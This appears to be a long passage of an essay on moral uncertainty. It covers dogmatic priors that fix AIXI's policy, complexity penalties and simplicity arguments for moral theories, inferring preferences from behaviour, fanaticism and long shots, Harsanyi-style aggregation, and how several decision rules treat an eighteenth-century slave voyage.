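Here *ε* is a small positive number. The new mixture, which they call a dogmatic prior, still gives every computable environment some weight and still corresponds to a universal machine. They prove that if AIXI has followed *π* so far, and the average future reward expected under *ξ* for continuing to follow it is above *ε*, then the next action in *π* is the only optimal one.

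With *ε* at 0.01, for example, *ν* has about 99% of the weight and *ξ* has about 1%. Both make the same predictions while AIXI follows *π*, so these weights never change. If AIXI departs from *π*, it expects 0 under *ν* and at most 1 under *ξ*, for a weighted average of at most about 0.0099. If it expects even 0.02 from following *π*, it keeps doing so, although some other policy might earn a reward of 1 in every cycle. AIXI could learn that *ν* is false only by departing from *π*, and under its prior, departing always has a lower expected value than following *π*.

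The language that produces this prior can look harmless because translating programs from the original machine to the bad one takes few bits. Leike and Hutter put the maximum at −log₂ *ε* bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits here. A normal prior would give *ν* very little weight, yet under the dogmatic prior *ν* determines almost everything AIXI does. This kind of capture comes from the complexity prior itself and happens even though every reward is bounded.

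For example, in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing. Under another prior, the policy "do nothing" scores close to the maximum on a standard measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by complexity. The threat doesn't affect an agent that maximizes only its next reward, and that agent does succeed at prediction.

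They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps. The machine scrambles the agent's first *m* actions in every possible way, so none of them affects what the agent expects to happen, and every policy is optimal. In this case the translation takes *m* bits, so the machine becomes stranger the longer the agent lives.

A moral version of *ν* would agree with an ordinary theory about everyone who follows some rule, but hold that breaking the rule once is as bad as anything can be. People are better placed than AIXI to reject such a theory, since they can consider whether breaking the rule would be so terrible without breaking it. This helps with a general rule, such as a ban on lying, because people can imagine many cases where it applies, but it doesn't help with an exception that concerns only the choice a person now faces.

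### Attempts at repair

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by studying a process that moves from one machine to another. The probability of each move depends on the length of the shortest program that makes the first machine simulate the second. Müller looked for the long-run share of time the process spends on each machine. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no stable set of shares exists.

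Another option is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines that have short translators to and from it. Translating from the bad machine back to the original takes roughly as many bits as describing *π*, *ε* and the original machine. The requirement therefore excludes dogmatic priors built around complicated policies, but not those built around a very short policy such as "always do nothing". It also just moves the question to the choice of reference machine, as Leike and Hutter point out.

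The agent could also explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, adds exploration to a Bayesian agent. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever language it starts with. But it has to take actions to which it assigns a very high probability of being harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap where no action makes any difference, because every action is then the best available. In ethics, exploring would mean doing things that are wrong according to one's most credible theories. It isn't clear what one would learn from this, because acting on a theory doesn't usually reveal whether it is true.

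More recent work still depends on the choice of language. In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter still gave each environment a weight of 2^−*K*, which they describe as the convention. Their paper also contains an example in which a further convention matters, namely how to interpret missing probability. An agent can choose action 1, which gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half as much at each step. If the missing half of the probability means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance about what comes next, and the agent assumes the lowest reward on offer from then on, always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3, according to a calculation made for this report. Two designers who agree on the language and the utility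 function could therefore still build agents that behave differently, because they interpret missing probability differently.

### What would settle the two objections

The objection about stakes depends on whether there is a fact about how the stakes on one theory compare with those on another. If there isn't, we have to put the theories on a common scale ourselves, and amplifying a theory won't increase its influence if our method gives the theory and its amplifications the same scale. If there is such a fact, the penalty needs a common limit on stakes, and we need a reason for that limit beyond the wish to avoid capture. Judgements about which acts are right can't provide that reason, because a theory and its amplifications agree on all of them. The evidence would have to concern stakes directly, such as a considered judgement that a lie can't be a billion times worse on an absolutist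 theory than a death is on a utilitarian one. It is an open question whether anyone can make such judgements reliably.

The objection about language is easier to test. Researchers could write several moral theories in a few existing formal languages that share a vocabulary of general moral concepts, and measure how many bits an exception adds in each. The languages would not need to agree closely. In the choice among 100 applicants, an exception that adds 40 bits in one language could add as few as 7 in another and A would still win. If the ordinary theory's value has to cover 1,000 such choices, the exception would need to add at least 17 bits. Researchers would have to fix the languages and vocabulary before anyone knew which official, applicants and grant the test would use.

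## Whether simplicity is a sign of moral truth

Fixing the languages and vocabulary in advance would stop people from rigging a complexity penalty, but it wouldn't show that the penalty is justified. Anyone who uses it needs a reason to think simpler moral theories are more likely to be right, or some other reason to prefer them.

The rule "always do nothing" is about as short as a moral theory can be. Suppose it takes 10 bits to state, while a plausible ethics takes 200, even in a language that already has words for welfare, harm and promising. A simplicity penalty that halves a theory's credence for each extra bit would make "always do nothing" 2^190 (about 10^57) times more credible than the plausible ethics before any evidence comes in. A defender of the penalty has to explain why length should count at all, and how evidence could ever overcome a difference that large.

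### Moral intuitions as noisy data

One argument for simplicity compares ethics to curve fitting. Beckstead (2013), in his dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, credits Robin Hanson with the comparison. A scientist doesn't expect a good curve to pass through every data point, because some measurements are wrong. Beckstead thinks moral intuitions are wrong quite often too. Past societies accepted practices that now seem absurd, psychologists have found that irrelevant factors sway people's judgements, and some of our deepest moral convictions contradict one another.

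The noisier the data, the weaker the evidence from a theory's fit with them, and the more the theory's prior probability matters. Beckstead concludes that philosophers shouldn't reject a theory because of a few counterexamples. He would give more weight to prior views about which theories are likely to be true and to basic standards of reasoning, "perhaps including simplicity".

A theory that fits every intuition also fits the mistaken ones, which can make it wrong about new cases. Suppose, for example, that a simple rule is correct and people's intuitions are wrong at random in 10 cases out of 100. The rule then agrees with 90 of the intuitions. Someone who wants a perfect fit adds ten exceptions, one for each mismatch, and each exception also applies to a different one of the next 100 cases. The simple rule is right in all 100 new cases, but the theory with exceptions is wrong in ten. That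 theory also predicts people's new intuitions less accurately, matching about 82 of them, compared with about 90 for the simple rule.

Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, gives Kant as a historical example. Kant held that we should treat the humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means, a principle that doesn't distinguish between men and women. Yet he also accepted, as people around him did, that husbands were superior to their wives. This had the same effect as adding a clause to the principle to fit the opinions of the time. Powers points out that a theory with this clause would also approve of unequal pay and inequality in public life.

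Powers sees a similar danger in work on the trolley problem, where philosophers revise their principles to fit ever stranger cases. In one case, turning a trolley away from five people kills someone whose body stops a tractor that was also about to hit the five.

One objection is that ethics doesn't depend on observation and so needs different methods from science. Sevilla, in *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, reports Beckstead's reply that people also learn from examples in subjects that don't depend on observation. A mathematics student, for instance, might test several functions to see whether every differentiable function is continuous.

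The comparison with curve fitting shows that fit isn't the only thing that matters, but it gives only modest support to a complexity penalty. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties between theories that are alike in every other relevant respect. A rule that halves a theory's weight for every extra bit goes much further.

### The case for complicated theories

W. D. Ross listed seven prima facie duties: to keep promises, make amends, show gratitude, be just, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. He thought it more important for a theory to fit what we believe on reflection than to be simple. In one of his examples, keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for another. If only the total good matters, you should break the promise, but Ross thought it obvious that you should keep it.

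A defender of the simpler theory can reply that breaking promises usually does harm, and that people apply the habit of keeping them even in a case where the figures already include all the harm. Beckstead advises suspicion of intuitions that fit a known pattern of bias, which supports this reply. But the claim that welfare matters also rests on intuition, so Ross could raise the same suspicion about the simpler theory.

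Ross's list of seven duties isn't obviously overfitted either. If the duties have fixed weights, seven is few compared with the thousands of judgements they have to fit. The list would be overfitted if Ross changed the weights to get the verdict he wanted in each case.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts that no short principle captures, and that leaving out even one could be disastrous. A powerful machine that pursued everything people value except novelty might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated forever. If he is right, every short theory of what people value is false, and the penalty seems to favour the wrong theories at the start.

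### Why simplicity counts in science

Philosophers widely presume that simpler theories are better, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) asks whether the reasons for this presumption in science carry over to philosophy. He tests four of these reasons on the disputes over whether the mind is physical and whether properties such as redness exist in addition to the things that have them. None supports the simpler side in either dispute. In *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, Lange (2022) notes that Elliott Sober also reached a negative conclusion in 2015.

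Huemer admits that other philosophical cases might turn out differently, and he doesn't discuss ethics. He also measures simplicity by the number of things a theory posits, while a complexity penalty is based on the number of bits needed to state the theory. When we apply his four reasons to moral theories, the results are mixed.

One reason to trust simplicity is that scientists rely on it and make accurate predictions. Ethics has no comparable record of success, so this argument doesn't apply to ethics without some further explanation of why simplicity works.

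Another reason to favour simpler theories is that credences over an endless series of ever more complicated theories have to shrink towards zero. Huemer thinks this is irrelevant to the dispute about the mind, because the competing views are not steps in an infinite series. Moral theories do form such a series, because we can always add another duty or exception. But credences only have to shrink eventually. Someone could consistently give the most credence to theories of about 200 bits and less to anything shorter or longer, and "always do nothing" would then no longer get extra credence for being simple.

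Huemer himself favours an account based on how risky a theory's predictions are. If your lamp and computer go off at the same moment, a power cut is the best explanation, because two separate failures could have happened at any two times. But if you come home after six months and find both off, a burned-out bulb and a crashed computer are more likely. The power cut is still the simpler explanation, but its simplicity no longer counts in its favour.

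Suppose two moral theories predict people's answers to ten yes-or-no moral questions, which have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. The rigid theory allows only one combination, and the flexible theory allows 64, all equally likely. If people answer as the rigid theory predicts, their judgements support it 64 times as strongly as they support the flexible one. Simplicity therefore counts in a theory's favour only when the theory predicts the judgements correctly. Ross would say that theories based on total good have already failed to predict people's judgements about promises.

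Huemer's remaining account is that there are far more complicated theories than simple ones, so each complicated theory gets a smaller share of the credence, even if the truth is probably complicated. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the right moral theory takes 200 bits and gives only 1% to theories of 10 bits. There are at most 1,024 theories of 10 bits, so they get about one in 100,000 each. There could be as many as 10^60 theories of 200 bits, and each would then get about 10^−60. So someone who agreed with Yudkowsky that the moral truth is complex could still start with far less credence in any particular complex theory than in "always do nothing".

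This argument also counts against exception theories, without assuming that morality is simple. Suppose the official choosing among 100 applicants is 99% sure that the truth is her ordinary theory plus one exception, for a single pair of an official and an applicant somewhere in the world. If she has no idea which pair it is and spreads her credence evenly over all 800 billion, her credence in the exception for applicant X is about one in a trillion. Nearly all the other exceptions concern other officials, so those theories agree with the ordinary theory about her choice. Applicant A is therefore the best choice by a wide margin. To reach a different result, she would need a reason to single out X.

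This may be a better justification for penalising exceptions than a general preference for simplicity, but it depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Huemer found any such division too arbitrary in the dispute about the mind. Dividing exceptions by official and applicant seems less arbitrary, but someone who began with "an exception for X" and "no exception for X" could give that exception half the credence.

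### Weighing theories by the intuitions they predict

The prior matters less if evidence can correct it. Hänni and Popper adapt a theorem about decisions over time to show how this could work in ethics. A person repeatedly considers a moral proposition and notices whether it seems true to her. If *b₁* to *bᵣ* are the answers so far, she should choose the act *a* that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \, P_i(b_1, \dots, b_r)\, c_i(a)$$

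Here *wᵢ* is the starting weight of theory *i*, *Pᵢ* is the probability those answers had in advance under that theory, and *cᵢ*(*a*) is the expected choiceworthiness of act *a* under it. They prove that if someone's way of choosing doesn't have this form, some other way would be better on at least one theory and worse on none. The proof doesn't fix the starting weights, so it fits a complexity penalty or almost any other prior.

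Suppose "always do nothing" and the plausible ethics both imply that intuitions are right 90% of the time. The person considers whether to pull a drowning child out of a pond and has the intuition that she should. The probability of her having that intuition is 0.9 if the plausible ethics is true and 0.1 if "always do nothing" is true, so the odds shift by a factor of nine toward the plausible ethics. Sixty independent cases like this would overcome the 2^190 head start of "always do nothing".

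Finding sixty independent cases may be difficult. Hänni and Popper describe someone who feels it would be wrong to eat meat for dinner, and later feels the same about eating it as a late-night snack. She learns very little from the second intuition, because a single error could explain both. They suggest morality might vary along a limited number of independent dimensions, such as freedom versus order. They name four and guess there are about twenty more. If there are 24 dimensions and each supplies one case as informative as the drowning child, the evidence totals about 76 bits, far less than the 190 needed.

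The model also assumes that the moral facts never change and that a person's intuitions are somehow connected to them. Theories can disagree about how often intuitions are wrong, and "always do nothing" does better if it treats them as worthless. In that case it gives every answer a probability of 0.5, and the plausible ethics needs about 225 independent cases before it becomes as probable as "always do nothing".

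A version that is even harder to refute predicts exactly which intuitions people will have and implies that all of them are mistaken, so no intuition can count against it. But to make those predictions, it must contain roughly the same information as the plausible theory, so it takes about 210 bits instead of 10. It therefore loses its advantage in simplicity and has about a thousandth of the plausible theory's weight.

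An exception theory escapes this kind of evidence more easily, because it agrees with the ordinary theory about every case the official has considered before. She could still ask herself whether X deserves the grant for some reason other than the number of lives saved. If her intuition is that X does not, and it is right 90% of the time, this counts against the exception by a factor of nine, or about 3 bits. Asking herself again adds almost no evidence, since the same error could explain both answers. The other 40 bits against the exception come from the prior.

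### Inferring what a person wants

AI researchers often try to work out what people want from their behaviour rather than by asking about their intuitions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour isn't enough to determine what they want, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

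They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. This is her policy, *π*. An explanation of it has two parts. The reward function *R* says how much she values each action in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The planner *p* turns rewards into behaviour, and includes all her biases and mistakes. The explanation fits if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any reward function, some planner would turn it into a given person's behaviour, so her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Researchers usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations.

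Suppose Dana wants to be healthy but eats chocolate every night because she has little self-control. At least three other explanations fit everything she does:

- She values nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards.
- She is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does.
- She hates everything she does, and her planner always picks the action she values least.

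All three explanations are nearly as simple as possible. Each needs only a program for Dana's behaviour and a short addition, such as an instruction to reward whatever action the program produces. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, because running its planner on its rewards would produce her behaviour.

The sensible explanation probably takes more bits, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of people's biases would have to include details like this.

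Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument only as a conjecture. They support it by noting that people disagree about what counts as rational and by citing Yudkowsky and others on the complexity of human values. If the sensible explanation took 100 more bits to describe than the absurd ones, a complexity penalty would favour each absurd one by about 10^30 to 1.

Another explanation reverses both parts of the sensible one, so that Dana wants to be unhealthy and her planner does the opposite of what it normally would. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour is the same. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this explanation is about as complex as the original in any language that can state such basic operations briefly.

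Moral intuitions raise the same difficulty. An ordinary theory combined with "intuitions are usually right" predicts the same intuitions as the opposite theory combined with "intuitions are usually wrong". If both theories had equal credence and exactly opposite scores, they would cancel out, and a single-act theory with any credence above zero could break the tie. If the opposite theory took 3 more bits to describe, it would have an eighth of the ordinary theory's weight, and the ordinary theory would keep seven eighths of its lead.

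The shortest program for Dana's behaviour may contain something like her real preferences, because a few goals can generate a lot of behaviour. But nothing in the program would identify that part as what she wants. She could tell us, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how rational they are. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. One attempt that Armstrong and Mindermann describe as promising starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. A complexity penalty on moral theories requires similar assumptions. Background knowledge about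 welfare and promises makes a plausible ethics shorter to state, but someone applying the penalty must also assume that intuitions are right more often than wrong.

### Moral facts and human attitudes

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, penalizing complex theories assumes that these truths are likely to be simple, and it is hard to see why they should be. A realist could hold that moral laws are few and general, like the laws of physics, but Ross would deny this, and particularists would deny that there are any such laws.

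Simple theories may still be useful to a realist. Powers, who assumes realism, distinguishes a moral law, which helps to make acts right or wrong, from a moral model, which only predicts which acts are right or wrong. A simple model can be false and still predict better than a complicated one. This is a reason to use simple models in practice, but not to give them more credence, because credence measures how likely a theory is to be true.

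Other philosophers think a moral theory systematises people's attitudes, or the attitudes they would have after reflection. On this view, curve fitting is a natural method, because the theory describes human psychology. But human psychology is complicated, so Yudkowsky's objection is stronger here. People may also want simple rules because they are easier to teach and enforce. That is a practical reason to adopt a rule, though, and a large language of duties might still describe their attitudes better.

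Exception theories are less of a threat on this second view, where rightness depends on the official's attitudes after reflection. A realist can't entirely rule out a hidden moral fact in favour of X. On the second view, the exception is true only if she would come to favour X for no general reason, and she has a lifetime of evidence that she doesn't think that way. The reversed theories are also harder to take seriously, since her considered attitudes could not all be the opposite of what is right for her. But she still has to decide which attitudes count as considered, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument gives reason to think she can't do this from her behaviour alone.

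### Testing theories on unseen cases

Researchers could test the value of simplicity by collecting people's considered judgements on several thousand varied cases and fitting theories of different lengths to half of the judgements. They would see how well each theory predicted the other half. If predictions kept improving as theories grew from 50 bits to 500, Ross and Yudkowsky would have a strong case. If predictions stopped improving at 100 bits, the clauses added after that point would probably be overfitting.

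Powers doubts that this would work well in ethics. It isn't clear which cases to hold back, or whether there are enough good judgements to spare. Anyone can check a weather forecast by looking at the sky, but there is no comparable way to check a moral judgement about a trolley case.

The test also can't detect a bias that affects both halves of the data. In the earlier example, the ten mistaken intuitions were random. If they came from a bias that everyone shares, the theory with ten exceptions would predict all 100 new intuitions and still be morally wrong in ten cases. So for a realist, even perfect prediction might not be evidence of truth. Someone who thinks ethics systematises attitudes has a problem only if people would give up the bias on reflection.

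*Future-proof ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests instead judging an approach by whether it leads to decisions that look better in hindsight, after much moral progress. Researchers could apply this test to older theories by comparing them with later judgements. Kant's principle does better without the clause about husbands, because it then condemns the unequal marriages that he accepted. A single example proves little, but a larger collection would show whether later generations tend to reject the general principles in older theories or the exceptions to them. People today would still be judging progress by their own standards.

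Testing other cases can't refute an exception that applies only to X, but it could show how common such exceptions are. Suppose researchers examined 10,000 varied cases and found no considered judgement that favoured one person without any general reason. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such estimates, would put the chance of finding one in the next case at about one in 10,000. Dividing that chance equally among the official's 100 applicants gives one in a million for X. To decide her single choice, X's theory needs a credence of more than 1 in 101. The estimate assumes that her choice is like the cases studied, and she would need a reason to think otherwise.

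## Whether extreme theories should be curbed at all

All the remedies so far are based on the assumption that capture is a fault. When Ross raised the problem in 2006, one reply he considered was to accept the result, however counterintuitive. Doug, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying, would then have to let ten people die. Hardly anyone likes that verdict, but rules that avoid such verdicts also have strange consequences, which some philosophers think are worse.

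MacAskill and colleagues find Doug's verdict unacceptable, but they deny that it counts against MEC in particular, because uncertainty about facts causes the same problem. Nobody can completely rule out that there is an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, or that science will one day find a way to produce infinitely good outcomes. Someone who maximises expected value would have to pursue these possibilities however unlikely they were. They know of no wholly satisfactory solution, but they expect the best solution for uncertainty about facts to be the best one for uncertainty about moral theories too.

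They also point out that Doug's problem depends on how he compares the two theories. On the natural comparison, a life has the same value on both theories, and a lie is infinitely worse than a death on absolutism. But a lie could instead be equally bad on both, in which case a life is worth infinitely less on absolutism than on utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues treat the two comparisons as two versions of utilitarianism. If Doug gives the second version at least one ninety-ninth as much credence as he gives absolutism, he should lie according to MEC. That verdict is better, but it depends on a version of utilitarianism with infinitely higher stakes than the first.

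### In favour of long shots

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) directly defends long shots. In its main example, you have $2,000 to give to charity. One charity would spend it on bed nets and certainly prevent one death. The other researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. A donation there would have perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives.

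If you maximise expected value, and value grows with the number of happy lives, you should fund the research. Wilkinson defends a more general principle he calls Fanaticism. According to this principle, for any amount of value you could have for certain, and any probability above zero, some finite amount of value is so large that a chance of getting it at that probability is better than the sure thing.

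Most people's first reaction is that this must be wrong. Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

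Bradley Monton objects that we only live once, so a person who takes long shots will almost certainly never see one succeed. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when people choose for themselves, but replies that how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions, and that with enough attempts even long shots eventually succeed.

This reply is much weaker for moral theories. A thousand unlikely medical projects can succeed or fail independently, so a few may succeed. A false moral theory is false in every decision anyone makes, so acting on it a million times doesn't improve the odds.

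### A chain of good trades

A stronger argument doesn't depend on repetition. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents a case in which you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², then 1,000 years with a probability of 0.999³, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, and you die that night.

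Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, which means it would give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something big enough. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's Fanaticism.
- It is timid, which means that at some point it refuses to accept a slightly lower probability, however much larger the prize becomes.
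- It is non-transitive, which means it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

Few people want to give up transitivity, so the choice is mostly between recklessness and timidity.

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity also affects prizes that are unlikely to begin with, so it is not simply caution when the prize is already enormous. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and would then save 1,000 people. A modification would let it save 10,000, except that in one case out of a hundred it would save 999. That is surely an improvement. A second modification raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the other to 998. After 1,000 modifications, the machine saves 10^1003 people with a probability of 9.9% and otherwise nobody. On a timid view, this could be no better than the original machine, although every step looked like an obvious improvement.

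Timid views can also make a decision depend on unrelated facts. Suppose you can save 50 people for certain or take a 65% chance of saving 100. If you use the bounded function that Baker discusses, which never rises above 100, the sure rescue scores 46.2 and the gamble 49.5, so you should gamble. But if the total also includes 200 units of good from ancient Egypt, the sure rescue scores 98.7 and the gamble 98.4, so you should choose the sure rescue. You would therefore need to know how much good there was in ancient Egypt before deciding.

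Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects Fanaticism either faces some version of this Egyptian problem or must sometimes refuse a gamble that she knows she would accept if she learned more, no matter what she learned. He defends the argument against more recent critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

Another problem with ignoring small probabilities is that it makes decisions extremely sensitive to tiny changes in them. Under the trimmed mean, for instance, a high-stakes theory can go from having no influence to deciding the matter when its credence rises from 10% to 10.1%.

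Beckstead and Thomas don't conclude that people should be reckless. Reckless views conflict with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and also rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite payoff. But they argue that if a person handles her uncertainty about what is valuable by maximising expected utility, giving recklessness any credence at all makes her reckless too.

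### What the defence covers

The devil's chain concerns how to act on given probabilities, not which probabilities to have, so it is no objection to giving arbitrary theories very little credence. The official who must choose among 100 applicants could accept Wilkinson's principle and still give the exception for applicant X a trillionth of the ordinary theory's credence. The argument is a much stronger objection to the median, the trimmed mean and bounded functions, which leave the credences unchanged and limit an unlikely theory's influence on the decision.

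The argument for taking long shots also gives little support to single-act theories. A long shot is worth taking because the prize really is enormous. The theory that only funding X matters had no larger total than its rival. Its advantage came from the method of rescaling, so a defender of long shots has no reason to respect it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Hänni and Popper offer an argument for weighted sums that doesn't rely on anyone's reaction to long shots. Their version of Harsanyi's theorem has four assumptions:

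- There are finitely many possible outcomes, and the options include every gamble over them.
- Each moral theory ranks these gambles in a way that satisfies the axioms of expected utility. The ranking is complete and transitive. It is also continuous, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Finally, it satisfies independence, so mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
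- The person's own ranking satisfies these axioms as well.
- She respects unanimity. If every theory ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so does she.

It follows that she ranks options as if by the score

$$U(a) = w_0 + w_1c_1(a) + w_2c_2(a) + \dots + w_nc_n(a)$$

where *cᵢ*(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of *a* on theory *i* and none of the weights *w₁* to *wₙ* is negative. The weights must stay the same from one choice to the next, unless she learns something about morality in between.

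The theorem leaves the weights open because unanimity constrains the decision-maker only when the theories agree. If one theory ranks A above X and another ranks X above A, she can choose weights that favour either option without violating unanimity. Her weights also don't have to match her credences. If she has 1% credence in a theory, she could give it a weight of 0.0001, which amounts to applying MEC after dividing that theory's scores by 100.

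A complexity penalty therefore passes, since a theory's length doesn't change between decisions. Entropy and similarity discounts pass if the person calculates them once, over all possible decisions. But a weight of 1 on the theory about X and 0 on everything else also passes, because the theorem requires consistency, and a person can be consistent even if a single-act theory determines all their choices.

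It does count against bargaining. In an example from Hänni and Popper, a person has equal credence in two theories, A and B, and faces two choices. In the first choice, one option is worth 1 on A and 0 on B, and the other is worth 0 on A and 1 on B. The second choice is the same except that the first option is worth 2 on A. If the disagreement point is 0 on both theories, by Nash's formula she should toss a fair coin each time. A coin toss can maximize a weighted sum of the theories' values only if both options have the same weighted sum. That requires equal weights in the first choice and twice as much weight on B as on A in the second.

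If the values add up across the two choices, her inconsistency leads to a worse expected result on both theories than she could have had. The coin tosses give her an expected total of 1.5 on the first theory and 1 on the second. If she instead took the option that is better on the second theory in the first choice, and in the second choice gave a 90% chance to the option that is better on the first theory, the expected totals would be 1.8 and 1.1.

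Several other remedies fail for similar reasons. The trimmed mean can count different theories for different acts, and rescaling the theories separately for each decision changes their weights. A bounded function can favor an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose that, on every theory, a safe option is worth 100 and a risky one has equal chances of being worth 1,000 or 0. The risky option is worth 500 on average, so every theory ranks it higher. But if the person applies Baker's function to each outcome before averaging, the safe option scores 76 and the risky one 50.

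Defenders of these rules can reject an assumption, most obviously independence. Someone torn between two charities might prefer tossing a coin to giving everything to either one, because the coin gives each theory a fair chance. Independence rules out that preference if she considers the charities equally good, but the preference doesn't seem foolish.

The theorem also applies only to continuous theories, so it doesn't cover Doug's absolutism. If a lie is infinitely worse than a death, no gamble with any chance of the lie, however small, is exactly as good as the death. Theories that rank acts without measuring how far apart they are are also a problem, as Hänni and Popper acknowledge.

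### Baker's argument about stakes

Baker doubts that solutions from decision theory will carry over to moral uncertainty as MacAskill and colleagues hope, partly because of his objections to bounded functions and knowledge-first decision theory. He finds a similar weakness in Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which adds a function that can reduce the weight of unlikely good outcomes, for example by squaring probabilities. In his earlier example, a person has a credence of 0.00001 in a theory that gives an act a score of a million. Squaring reduces that credence to one in ten billion, so the act scores about 5 and the moderate theory's preferred act scores about 10. But if the unlikely theory gives the act a trillion, it scores about 105 and comes out ahead again. To prevent this however high the score, the function has to round small probabilities down to zero. It would then treat a gamble that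 carries a tiny chance of doom and otherwise pays a penny as if it were a free penny.

Normalisation prevents high-stakes theories from dominating decisions, but Baker thinks its drawbacks outweigh this benefit. He imagines someone with equal credence in two outlooks. One is Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries should make great sacrifices to help those in desperate need. The other is Dudeism, a self-styled religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches that life is short and complicated and that people should take it easy. It seems clear that she should put much more of her time and money into helping others than into leisure such as bowling. But normalisation gives Dudeism as much influence over her decision as Singer's argument.

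If the stakes on two theories can be compared, MacAskill and colleagues would keep the difference in stakes. But then normalisation doesn't protect against a theory whose stakes are enormous and can be compared with those of other theories.

The devil's chain shows why paying attention to stakes conflicts with avoiding capture. It begins with a person who is evenly divided between Singer and Dudeism and rightly favours aid. Each step lowers her credence in the demanding view by 0.1% and multiplies the stakes according to that view by ten. If stakes matter, each step strengthens the case for following it. After enough steps, she is sacrificing everything for a theory she hardly believes. A rule that prevents this must at some step treat a tenfold increase in the stakes as less important than a 0.1% reduction in credence.

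The chain assumes that credence can fall this slowly while the stakes rise. The devil can set the probabilities on his tickets, but nobody sets the probabilities of moral theories. If credence fell at least tenfold whenever the stakes rose tenfold, no step would make the demanding view more attractive. As with amplifications, though, it is difficult to find a reason for such a rule apart from its results.

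Baker concludes that the problem makes MEC much less plausible than rivals such as My Favourite Theory and the moral parliament. He adds that if we accepted capture, the most urgent task in ethics would be to compare theories with ever larger infinite stakes, which would lead philosophers into comparative religion and mysticism. People would then have to live by whichever theory ranked highest.

But the rivals also have problems. Under My Favourite Theory, someone with 51% credence in Dudeism and 49% in Singer's view would act on Dudeism alone and go bowling. And if Hänni and Popper are right, bargaining can leave a person worse off according to every theory she takes seriously.

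### A minority view that prevailed

Dudeism illustrates the objection to normalisation clearly, but it matters little how anyone treats Dudeism. The abolition of slavery is a more serious test. For a long time, only a minority of those with the power to end slavery thought it was a terrible wrong, though the people they enslaved already knew it was.

An imaginary eighteenth-century shipowner is deciding whether to carry captives across the Atlantic. The voyage would benefit him and his customers by 10 units and harm the captives by 30,000. He has 99% credence in a theory that gives the captives' interests no weight and 1% in one that gives everyone's interests equal weight. Under MEC the voyage scores 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−29,990) = −290, so he must not sail. The table shows how much credence he would need in the second theory for each rule to forbid the voyage.

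| Rule | Credence needed to stop the voyage |
|---|---|
| MEC with the real stakes | about 0.03% |
| Baker's bounded function | about 9% |
| Trimmed mean, removing up to 10% at each end | above 10% |
| Median | above 50% |
| MEC with equal range or equal variance | above 50% |

If he has 1% credence in the theory that counts the captives, he sails under every rule except the first. The parliament and the marketplace would do a little more for the captives than the other rules that let him sail. In the parliament, the theory's delegates might win some influence by trading votes, and in the marketplace, the theory might control 1% of his fortune, but he would probably still sail.

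All of these rules treat abolition the same as an arbitrary theory with the same numbers, because they use only credences and scores. Suppose he has 1% credence in the view that this one voyage is a catastrophe because of the ship's name, and the voyage also scores −29,990 on that view. Every threshold in the table stays the same. If abolition stops him under MEC, the theory about the ship's name does too.

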